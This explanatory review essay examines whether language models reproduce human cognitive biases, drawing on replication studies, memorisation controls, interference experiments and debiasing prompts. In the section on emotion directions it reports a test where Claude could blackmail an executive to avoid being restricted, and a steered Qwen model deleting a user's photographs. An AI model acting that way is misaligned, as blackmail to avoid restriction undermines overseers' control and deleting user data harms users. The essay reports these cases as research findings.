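Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychology studies with thousands of people, which makes it a good source of tests because it shows which findings hold up. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 of these studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of them, nearly all the runs gave the same answer to a key question, which made the planned analysis impossible. In the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, while the people in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four.

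In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 Many Labs 2 studies on four newer models. Nine of the findings had replicated in people and five had not. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, and dropped studies where a model gave too many unusable answers. Judging from their published scores, GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 showed two of the six remaining effects that had replicated in people and three of the four that had not. Three smaller models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each showed 38% to 71% of the effects that had replicated, and between them showed only one that had not. These rates are based on very few studies, and GPT-4o did better at a temperature of 0.5.

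Results from larger projects differ on how often models reproduce human effects. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a project in which more than 19,000 characters played by Claude 3.5 took part in 45 studies of media and communication. They reproduced 76% of the main effects and 68% of all 133 effects. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, found a lower rate when they tested ten models on 12 classic studies, even though they scored only hypotheses that later human research supported. In 50% of comparisons where people had shown an effect, the models showed no effect or the opposite one. Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't help on average.

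Model size accounts for some of the variation. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used nine experiments from operations management. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of them, and one with 72 billion reproduced seven.

The sizes of the effects match less well than their directions. When the models in Liu, Shang and colleagues' study got the direction right, 54% of their effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, and more of them were too large than too small. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also found overestimates when they had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects in 119,330 people. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, at 0.85 in an earlier version of the work by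 Hewitt and colleagues. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can be high even when the predictions are systematically too large.

The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results. But GPT-4 was asked to simulate other people, and a psychologist can predict that people will conform to a group without being a conformist. Accurate forecasts show that a model has learned something about people, but to find out whether it shares their biases, researchers have to test it without asking it to simulate anyone.

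In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found evidence of every bias in at least some of the models. A bias could easily meet that standard by luck. If each model had a 5% chance of showing a given bias by luck, the chance that at least one of the 20 would show it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

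For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million multiple-choice answers from 45 models and found behaviour consistent with eight biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. These percentages need a baseline, because a model picking at random between a biased and an unbiased option would look biased half the time.

### Memorised experiments

A model may give the human answer because its training data described the experiment. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticizes the many studies that give models published test items verbatim.

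Bayes' rule shows how much a familiar item weakens the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{bias}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{recall}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{bias})}{P(\text{recall})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{bias})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{recall})}$$

Suppose a biased model would give the human answer to a textbook item 80% of the time, and a model that remembers the textbook would give it 90% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.89, so the human answer is slight evidence of recall. On a new item with the same structure, the biased model would still give the human answer 80% of the time, but a model that relies on recall might give it only 20% of the time. The ratio is then 4, so the human answer is evidence of a bias.

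Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) took this precaution early, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They adapted Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure tells people to give someone electric shocks, and also wrote a new scenario with the same structure.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of good or bad actions from earlier research and changed their meaning while keeping most of the words. In one description, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and the new version changes "shame" to "shave". People's average rating of the act rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

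The four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original items, but at .46 to .64 on the reworded ones. The high original figures were not strong evidence, because people rated all 30 actions nearly 2 points or more from the middle of the scale. Calculations from the published averages show that labelling each action only as good or bad would also give a correlation of .99.

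The correlation between each model's old and new ratings was .99 for GPT-4o-mini but .80 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with .54 for people. The difference between Llama and people wasn't reliable after correction for multiple tests. All four models are old by late 2026.

One of the four was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) reports a check that found no sign of memorised prompts from those experiments. But the check looks for memorised text, and a model could have learned what people do in a framing experiment without being able to reproduce the text of one.

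### Playing the part of a participant

That kind of knowledge makes another explanation possible, that the model recognises the type of experiment and behaves as participants are supposed to. Using new items doesn't rule this out, because the model can still recognise the experiment's structure. Bose therefore separately varied whether the items were from the textbook or new and whether the prompt named the experiment.

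In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of several lines matches another after hearing a group agree on an obviously wrong answer. Framing here means preferring a sure option more when the outcomes are described as gains than as losses. The sunk cost effect is continuing with a failing project because of what one has already put into it. The table gives the size of each effect in gpt-oss-120b in percentage points, except for conformity, which is given as the percentage of wrong answers.

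| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New, unnamed | New, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | about 37 |
| Framing | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

A study that named the experiments and used only new items would have reported conformity and framing effects of roughly human size or larger, even though both effects vanish when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. Some of the model's conforming answers even included the correct line, along with a statement that the model was following the group.

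Memorised answers can't easily explain why framing was stronger on new items, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind. Naming the experiment may also have worked as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" implies how the model should respond. Bose suggests giving the task a false name, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study. If the model then followed the name instead of the task, it would be acting out the named bias.

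Llama 3.3 70B didn't conform even when Bose named the experiment in the prompt. When the prompt also described the model as cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed on 46% of the textbook items but only 4% of the new ones, which used invented symbols. This looks much more like recall of one famous experiment than a general tendency to follow groups.

Findings that failed to replicate offer another test of whether a model matches people's behavior or the published literature, because the two differ. In a 1993 study by Eldar Shafir, people judged a custody case between one parent who was average in every way and another who had strong good and bad points. People tended to choose the second parent both when asked whom to award custody and when asked whom to deny it. In the replication project Many Labs 2, the effect went slightly the other way (*d* = −0.13, against 0.35 in the original).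 GPT-3.5 showed the original effect, at *d* = 2.11.

If GPT-3.5 had the bias because it had absorbed how people decide, it should have resembled the larger human sample. It resembled the published claim instead, as did GPT-4o on three of the four failed findings in Saynova and colleagues' study. Four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the smaller models mostly didn't show this pattern.

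### Large effects from a small spread

GPT-3.5's effect in the custody study is also six times as large as the original. One reason may be that *d* is measured relative to the spread of the answers, which is often very small in a model. Suppose a change in wording raises the average answer on a seven-point scale by 0.6, both in people and in a model. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in people and 0.3 in the model, then

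$$d_{\text{people}}=\frac{0.6}{1.5}=0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\text{model}}=\frac{0.6}{0.3}=2$$

The change in wording had exactly the same effect on the average answer, but the model looks five times as biased.

People tend to think that a $45 scarf is a more generous gift than a $55 coat, because the scarf is expensive for a scarf. The effect was *d* = 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 for GPT-3.5 in Park and colleagues' study. Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects above 4 at their two lowest temperatures, the largest being 21.6. Averages on a seven-point scale can differ by at most 6 points, so a *d* of 21.6 on such a scale requires a standard deviation below 0.28.

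Raising the temperature usually reduced the effect sizes, but random word choice is not equivalent to differences between people, so researchers should also report the raw difference. In one of the studies that Liu, Shang and colleagues rebuilt, students rated other students as more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The gap was 1.71 points in people and typically 0.63 in the models. The human *d* was 1.31, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If a model's standard deviation were a fifth of that, its *d* would be about 2.4, nearly twice the human value, even though its raw gap was little more than a third as large.

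However, a small spread can't reverse the direction of an effect. Many Labs 2 confirmed that people think a teacher is more likely to call on a student who hasn't prepared (*d* = 0.18). GPT-3.5's answers showed the opposite effect (*d* = −2.49), so in this case the model really did answer differently from people.

### One question in many wordings

Small changes in how researchers present a question can also create or remove an effect. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation, it picked "strongly conservative", the last option, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it picked "strongly liberal" in 99.3% of runs. If they had tested only one order, a thousand nearly unanimous runs would have seemed conclusive.

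As with the essays about Putin, the remedy is to test more wordings, here with the options in different orders, rather than to repeat the same wording more times. According to Bose, an earlier study by Antonio Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models found that wording was the main source of uncertainty for most of the biases. Many effects looked reliable when Pagliaro counted every answer separately, but not when the test allowed for differences between wordings.

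Refusals can also distort the comparison between conditions. Bose asked gpt-oss-120b to divide points between two groups, to test whether it would favour its own. The model refused in 24% of cases when the prompt named the experiment and used the textbook groups, but in only about 2% when the prompt also gave it a personality. The remaining answers are therefore a different selection in each condition, which could produce a difference in favouritism or hide one. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

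### Where in training the biases come from

If a model still shows a bias after these controls, the origin of the bias may help explain it. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models. People wrote many of the replies used in tuning, so the models could have picked up the writers' biases. But tuning could also have brought out a tendency the models already had.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining (the original next-word training) or from instruction data. The researchers tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times per combination with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every version. If instruction data creates the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If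 pretraining creates them, versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases.

The versions grouped only loosely by pretrained model. On a score from −1 to 1, where 1 means completely separate groups, sorting by pretrained model scored 0.10 and sorting by instruction data scored 0.03. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of instruction data, but much of the variation between versions followed neither.

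Tuning still seems to be necessary for some biases to appear. One of the 32 was a form of belief bias, in which people judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After tuning on their usual data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most versions kept the direction of their pretrained model even when tuned on the other model's data, so pretraining apparently set the direction of this bias and tuning made it appear.

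OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so "pretraining" here covers more than the training text. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of tuning that takes less compute and leaves the original weights in place, which might understate the influence of tuning. Their second comparison partly addresses these problems, because versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned, with about 7 billion parameters each, also grouped by pretrained model.

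Tracing a bias to pretraining doesn't tell us whether the model learned it from people's biased judgements or from psychologists' descriptions of them, since the pretraining text contains both. Removing the descriptions and pretraining again would distinguish these explanations, but the cost kept Itzhak and colleagues from pretraining any models.

### Whether to call it cognition

Some critics think such experiments are unnecessary because a language model is "just" a next-word predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this dismissal "Justaism". They argue that the critics should say which capacity cognition requires and show that models lack it. This is a good objection because "next-word predictor" describes a task but not how the model does it. To predict what someone will choose in a framing experiment, a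 model might weigh gains and losses much as people do, or it might reproduce the finding from memorized training data.

Schröder and colleagues argue more specifically that training on text gives us reason to expect a model to handle similar wording similarly, but not similar meanings. The reworded beard item is the kind of failure this predicts. They also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning from observations alone can't feasibly produce a model that responds like people to every possible input. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace human participants with models in general. But it doesn't show that a model lacks any particular bias, because having one bias only requires matching people over a much smaller range of situations.

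Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) take no position on cognition in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, but they reach a similar conclusion about replacing participants with models. They argue that agreement between people and models in one set of experiments can't rule out systematic errors in the next. They recommend collecting some human answers in the new experiment and using them to correct the model's.

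*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns against holding models to a standard that people would fail. Human performance on reasoning tests also depends on familiarity with the task, so requiring models to succeed on completely new tasks may be too strict. This is a fair point about general abilities, but it has less force for biases, because psychologists also try to exclude participants who already know what an experiment is supposed to find.

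Psychological terms differ in how much they claim about a model. A framing effect is a difference between answers to two descriptions of the same choice, so a model can show one regardless of what happens inside it. "Dissonance" names a cause, so a researcher who applies the term to a model needs evidence of both that cause and the answers it would produce.

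## How a model's context differs from human memory

Most explanations of human carryover depend on memory. Selective accessibility, for example, assumes that facts recalled for one question are still in mind for the next. A language model has a transcript instead. Some of the resulting differences follow from the model's design, while others are inferred from experiments, so new results could overturn them.

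### Exact text and no clock

People reconstruct much of what they remember. In 1970, Bem and McConnell found that students whose opinions had shifted after writing an essay tended to recall having held the new opinion all along. A model doesn't have to reconstruct its earlier opinion because, by design, the exact words stay in its context unless the software has replaced old messages with a summary.

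Human memory tends to distort or invent details, whereas a model's mistakes about earlier text should mostly be real details taken from the wrong place. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave one variable a new value and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the current one. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and all 333 appeared in the text. In a separate test with dialogues about preferences, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values) to identify the current preference. Even when the model answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the information was available in the model but not used in its answer.

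By design, a model does no processing between turns. A person stuck in a mental set sometimes finds the solution after a break, but a model receives the same input whether the pause lasts a second or a year, unless the text includes dates. So a break alone can't free a model from a set, though text added in the meantime might.

How a text's influence changes with its distance from the question depends on what a model learned in training, so it has to be tested by experiment. Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference, clearly marked as out of date, closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B then returned old values 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never returned them in either version.

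The contrast with human memories, which fade over time, is smaller than it looks. In 1924, Jenkins and Dallenbach found that people remembered more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake. Forgetting in people therefore seems to depend too on what happens between learning and recall, not just on how much time passes.

### When deletion is exact

People often keep using information after learning that it was false, so we expect retracted information to retain some influence. Deleting text from a model's context removes its influence completely, but only if the software then reprocesses the remaining text from scratch.

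To avoid repeating work, the software stores what the network has computed for each earlier token in a key-value cache and reuses it for later tokens. If the software hides a passage in the cache without recomputing the later text, the passage can still influence the model's output, because the stored results for that text were computed while the passage was visible.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured this with 600 short histories. (A different Zhou and colleagues studied error-driven learning.) One history gives a comic-book character's creator and that person's workplace, then changes the creator. The researchers asked some questions about the original facts and others about the current ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

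| Model | Original facts: all text visible | Old record hidden | Old record deleted, rest reprocessed | Current facts: all text visible | Old record hidden | Old record deleted, rest reprocessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 |

With the old record hidden, the models still answered most questions about it. Deleting it and reprocessing the remaining text removed much more of its influence and improved the models' answers about the current facts. Deletion also shifts later words to new positions, so the effects of reprocessing and repositioning were tested separately. Reprocessing the text at its original positions lowered accuracy on the original facts by 20 to 41 points, while moving the stored values without recomputing them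 changed it by at most about one point. The models still gave some correct answers about the old record after deletion, but these don't show that deletion failed, because the right name usually appeared elsewhere in the text and the model could guess. A clean-slate run should therefore delete the suspect text and reprocess the rest.

### Copying circuits

Earlier text influences a model's output partly through copying. Attention heads are the many small units that carry out attention, and some of them, called *induction heads*, continue a sequence the way it went before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) summarises the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, if "The cat" appears again after "The cat sat on the mat", the model becomes more likely to continue with "sat on the mat".

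Suppose a model has written "Volume: 44.2" about a tree trunk and later writes "Volume:" again. If we treat "Volume:" and "44.2" as single tokens, the circuit works in three steps:

1. When the model processes "44.2", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it. This adds the information "comes after Volume:" to the position of "44.2".
2. When "Volume:" appears again, an induction head in a later layer matches it against that information and gives most of its attention to "44.2".
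3. The induction head copies "44.2" towards the output, which makes it the likelier next token.

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) calls these operations prefix matching and copying. Neither depends on whether the number is true or whether the model is committed to it. Similar copying may be part of the anchoring circuits that Owusu and colleagues traced.

Induction heads form during training without engineers building them in. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length. Because that transformer was simplified, the heads' role in larger models is an inference, but experiments support it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when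 all the induction heads in three small Qwen2.5 models were switched off, the two smallest fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences and the third got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

### Working out what kind of speaker is writing

Copying explains why a model repeats a particular number better than it explains why a model keeps answering in the same manner. To explain the manner, it helps to think of the model as inferring what kind of author wrote the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, everything in the transcript is evidence about which character is speaking.

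Take a predictor that considers two kinds of author. Careful authors get 5% of their lines wrong, and careless ones get 50% wrong. At first, the odds that this author is careless are 1 to 99. Each wrong line multiplies those odds by 0.50/0.05 = 10:

| Wrong lines so far | Odds that the author is careless | Probability | Chance that the next line is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 5% |
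| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% | 46% |

The first error barely changes the prediction, but the next two change it completely. A correct line multiplies the odds by only 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53, so it takes nearly four correct lines to undo one error. This predictor would tend to follow bad work with more bad work even if it could do better.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula based on this idea. Let *N* be the number of examples in the context that fit a certain persona. The log odds that the model answers as that persona are

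$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here *b* is the model's starting belief, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. The last term covers activation steering, in which researchers add a direction associated with the persona to the network's internal values. *m* is how much they add, and *a* is how strongly the model responds.

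The experiment used five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Each example asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the assistant's turn gave the persona's answer. As the number of examples in the context increased, up to 128, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B answered as the persona followed an S-curve. Steering towards the persona shifted the curve so that fewer examples were needed. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. The predicted number of examples needed to switch the model to the persona correlated with the actual number at 0.97.

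The discount α can change that number a lot. With *b* = −4.6 (odds of about 1 to 99), γ = 1 and no steering, the model would switch after about 5 examples if α were 0, but after about 21 if α were 0.5.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because the researchers fitted four parameters to each dataset and tested them on the same persona, and many smooth S-curves would also fit well. It is better evidence that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds, since the theory predicts this. But the formula includes a discount that ordinary Bayesian updating on independent examples doesn't need, so it describes the behaviour without proving that the model weighs hypotheses. The researchers also tested only small models, and steering had no clear effect on some of them, such as phi-4-mini.

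### Outdated values that get in the way

Proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts recall of newer information, as when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the current one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it using 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". They gave each category a series of 3 to 400 values, mixed the updates for different categories together, and then asked the models for the latest value in every category.

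Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Longer prompts were not the only cause. When Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories a model had to report, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to under 5% with all 46.

The simplified model that Guo and colleagues analyse gives one reason for a curve like this. In it, the probability of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current value gets 20 times as much attention as any single old value:

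$$\frac{20}{20+5}=80\%,\qquad \frac{20}{20+20}=50\%,\qquad \frac{20}{20+80}=20\%$$

The current value's share falls by 30 points each time the number of old values quadruples, from 5 to 20 and then to 80, even though no old value has become stronger. A model that always picked the most likely word would still be right in this example. But attention varies from one value to another, so the more old values there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets more attention than the current value.

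This explanation is incomplete because the order of updates also matters. When Wang and Sun grouped the updates by category instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

In the human studies that Wang and Sun cite, interference levels off as outdated items accumulate, and people do better when told to forget the old ones. Those studies asked people to track only a few items at a time, so the comparison is loose. The models showed neither pattern. Their accuracy kept falling, and an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a category improved it by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score. Wrong answers also clustered around the instruction's position and were often values from just before it.

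A fake exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The exchange may have helped by making the earlier list look like part of a finished task, whereas "forget" only added more text about the old values.

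*Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that in standard attention every entry in the cache takes part in every step, and nothing selectively blocks old ones. A model can still learn to give old entries almost no weight. When Guo and colleagues gave models 256 old values, GPT-4o answered with an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. The newest models still fail on harder versions. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. These logs also require working out the consequences of many linked moves, so not every error comes from interference. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports more interference when developers store a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

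Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared how much earlier values interfere with recall of later ones, and the reverse. They gave 39 models a similar list and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models were less affected by interference when asked for the first value. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new material interfering with memory of the old more than the reverse.

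The layout of the list may partly explain the reversal. The list opens with one value for each of the 46 categories, so the first values are all together, while the latest ones are scattered among other updates. Some of the published scores also look wrong. Llama 3.2 3B reportedly recalled none of the first values correctly when each category had three values, but 76% of them when each had 300. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours the earliest text, but Guo and colleagues found that when models returned an outdated value, it was often one of the most recent outdated values.

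### Lasting states and rebuilt ones

Dissonance theory relies on discomfort as well as memory. In 1974, Zanna and Cooper gave people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. People who had freely agreed to write it usually changed their opinions, but not if they believed the pill would make them tense, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. A model has no body, so the arousal in that experiment has no direct counterpart. Whether something else inside a model could play the same role is an open question.

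Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activations to find a direction for each emotion. These directions affected behaviour in a test where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it rarer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar arrangement of positive and negative emotions in two small open models.

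A person who gets terrible news usually stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. The emotion directions in Claude mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the words coming next, though earlier emotions still had an influence. When a user said their marriage had been going badly or well and then described the same anniversary party, activation along the "happy" direction differed between the two versions throughout the description, especially just before Claude's reply.

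Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotion, so they suspect it had learned quirks of its training examples. They didn't find a lasting mood, but say their methods could have missed one.

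A model's internal values depend only on its weights and the text so far, unless someone interferes with them. Even if a mood lasted a whole conversation, the network would have computed it from the transcript. The experiments test only whether the network keeps such a state active at every word or retrieves it through attention when needed. Simhi and colleagues' angles can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare averages taken at the start of each answer. Developers who want a mood that doesn't depend on the text have to add it. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) did this with a separate variable that software updates after each turn. With this variable, the agent recovered gradually after a hostile exchange, but the agent did not when the software recomputed the emotion from scratch each turn.

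Asking a model how it feels is a poor way to check for discomfort. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction associated with pain to open models as they did neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed. As a control, Ferrara repeated the question with the same written answers in the context but without the direction. In 106 of 108 conditions involving pain, sadness or fear, the added direction improved the models' identification of the emotion by less than 2.5 percentage points. Yet a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly, and the pain direction also affected choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and at most 29% with the sadness direction.

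We would therefore learn little from a model's denial of discomfort after writing an essay. A better test would be to find a direction in the model's activations that is linked to inner conflict and is more active after a freely chosen essay than after one written on orders, and then suppress it. If suppressing it also removed the change of opinion, something in the model would be functioning as discomfort does in people.

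### The case for likeness

The strongest argument for comparing a model's use of context with human memory is that both may reflect reasonable inferences from recent experience. Anderson and Schooler showed in 1991 that the longer a word has been absent from newspaper headlines, the less likely it is to appear the next day, and that this probability falls in much the same way as human recall. On this view, memory makes the information people are likely to need easier to recall. For a similar reason, training a model to predict text should favor letting recent or repeated material influence its answers.

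This would explain why some of the same moderators affect people and models despite their different mechanisms. Rare sentence forms are stronger evidence about a writer than common ones, and anyone who knows little about a quantity should give more weight to a number they have just seen. Bigelow and colleagues also point out that their formula describes a model's average behaviour better than its individual answers, just as groups of people can come close to the best answer even when individuals don't.

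Reasonable inference can't explain why the models in Wang and Sun's experiment gave old values, because the instructions asked for the latest value and the text contained it. People make such errors too, usually because similar memories compete during recall. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that old and current values compete for a model's attention in a comparable way. But deleting the old values and reprocessing the text ends the competition in a model, and nobody can do that to a person's memory.

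## Why remedies made for people mislead, and what works on models

To reduce carryover, psychologists warn people about a misleading item, have them argue against it, slow them down, give them a break or calm them. Typing similar requests into a chatbot leaves the misleading text in the context and adds more text after it.

### Warnings and opposing evidence

Warnings, which should help people notice an influence and correct for it, have had only modest success. Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" helped only some of his participants, and Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that people still followed an anchor after a warning about anchoring.

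Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a more direct instruction. They used questions from a forecasting game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on Sunday. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature (68°F) and a prediction from another player, which was either 60°F or 76°F. On 12 questions of this kind, Lou and Sun tried four additions to the prompt. Their published averages give these mean anchoring indexes:

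| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

No addition lowered either index by more than 0.01. A model could reasonably give another player's prediction some weight, but not after an instruction to ignore it. The instruction attributed the hint to an "expert", which may have given it more authority. Wang and Sun's instruction to forget old values had a similarly small effect.

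Considering the opposite should bring to mind facts that the anchor didn't. In Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's study, car experts heard a price for a used car and then estimated its value. The price influenced them less if they listed arguments against it before giving their estimate.

In their closest test, Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. Its average estimate of the temperature in Ottawa was then 68.5°F, compared with 68.0°F when it saw neither. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions fell on either side of GPT-4's unanchored answer, and showing both brought its answer back close to the unanchored one. On the other four, its answer stayed well away from the unanchored one. For one of these, its average answer was 6 with no prediction, 9 or 11.7 with one prediction, depending on which it saw, and 10 with both.

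So this advice for people also works on models, though perhaps because the model averages the numbers it is given. The average of 60 and 76 is 68, so GPT-4 could have reached its Ottawa answer without considering the weather. But averaging doesn't explain every case. On another question, GPT-4's answers averaged 2,695 with one prediction and 3,738 with the other. The midpoint is 3,216, but with both predictions GPT-4 answered 3,078, exactly as it had with neither. The disagreement between the predictions may have led it to rely on the fact in the prompt instead. Either way, the user has to supply numbers on both sides of the right answer, and so must already know roughly where that is.

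### Slower thought

Slower thought should help if a fast, automatic process produces the first answer and deliberate checking can correct it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that no amount of extra deliberation reduced anchoring in the models it tested. But Huang, Bie and colleagues concluded that reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies they tested, though none eliminated it.

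In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, adding one line that asked the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering worked slightly better than extra deliberation. Anchoring fell a little on all five test questions and in five of the seven models, but the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). If anchoring were only copying, repeating the anchor should have made it worse. But the model also had to repeat the relevant numbers, which may have offset that effect.

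### Wrong drafts in the context

There is much more evidence on a demanding kind of slow thought, in which one reads a failed solution, finds the mistake and writes a better solution. People often learn this way, and many AI systems have a model revise its own draft or another model's. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The title refers to the tendency of a failed attempt in the context to lead to similar errors.

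The researchers gave 11 models eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. Three proprietary models did only the mathematics. For each task, the researchers collected wrong solutions from the three open models that did best on it. They kept only problems on which those models gave at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 13 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

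Each model solved each problem with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two, usually 16 times in each condition. When there was a draft, the prompt asked the model to check it step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give a full solution. These are the percentages of correct answers on the AIME 2025 problems for six of the models:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
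|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
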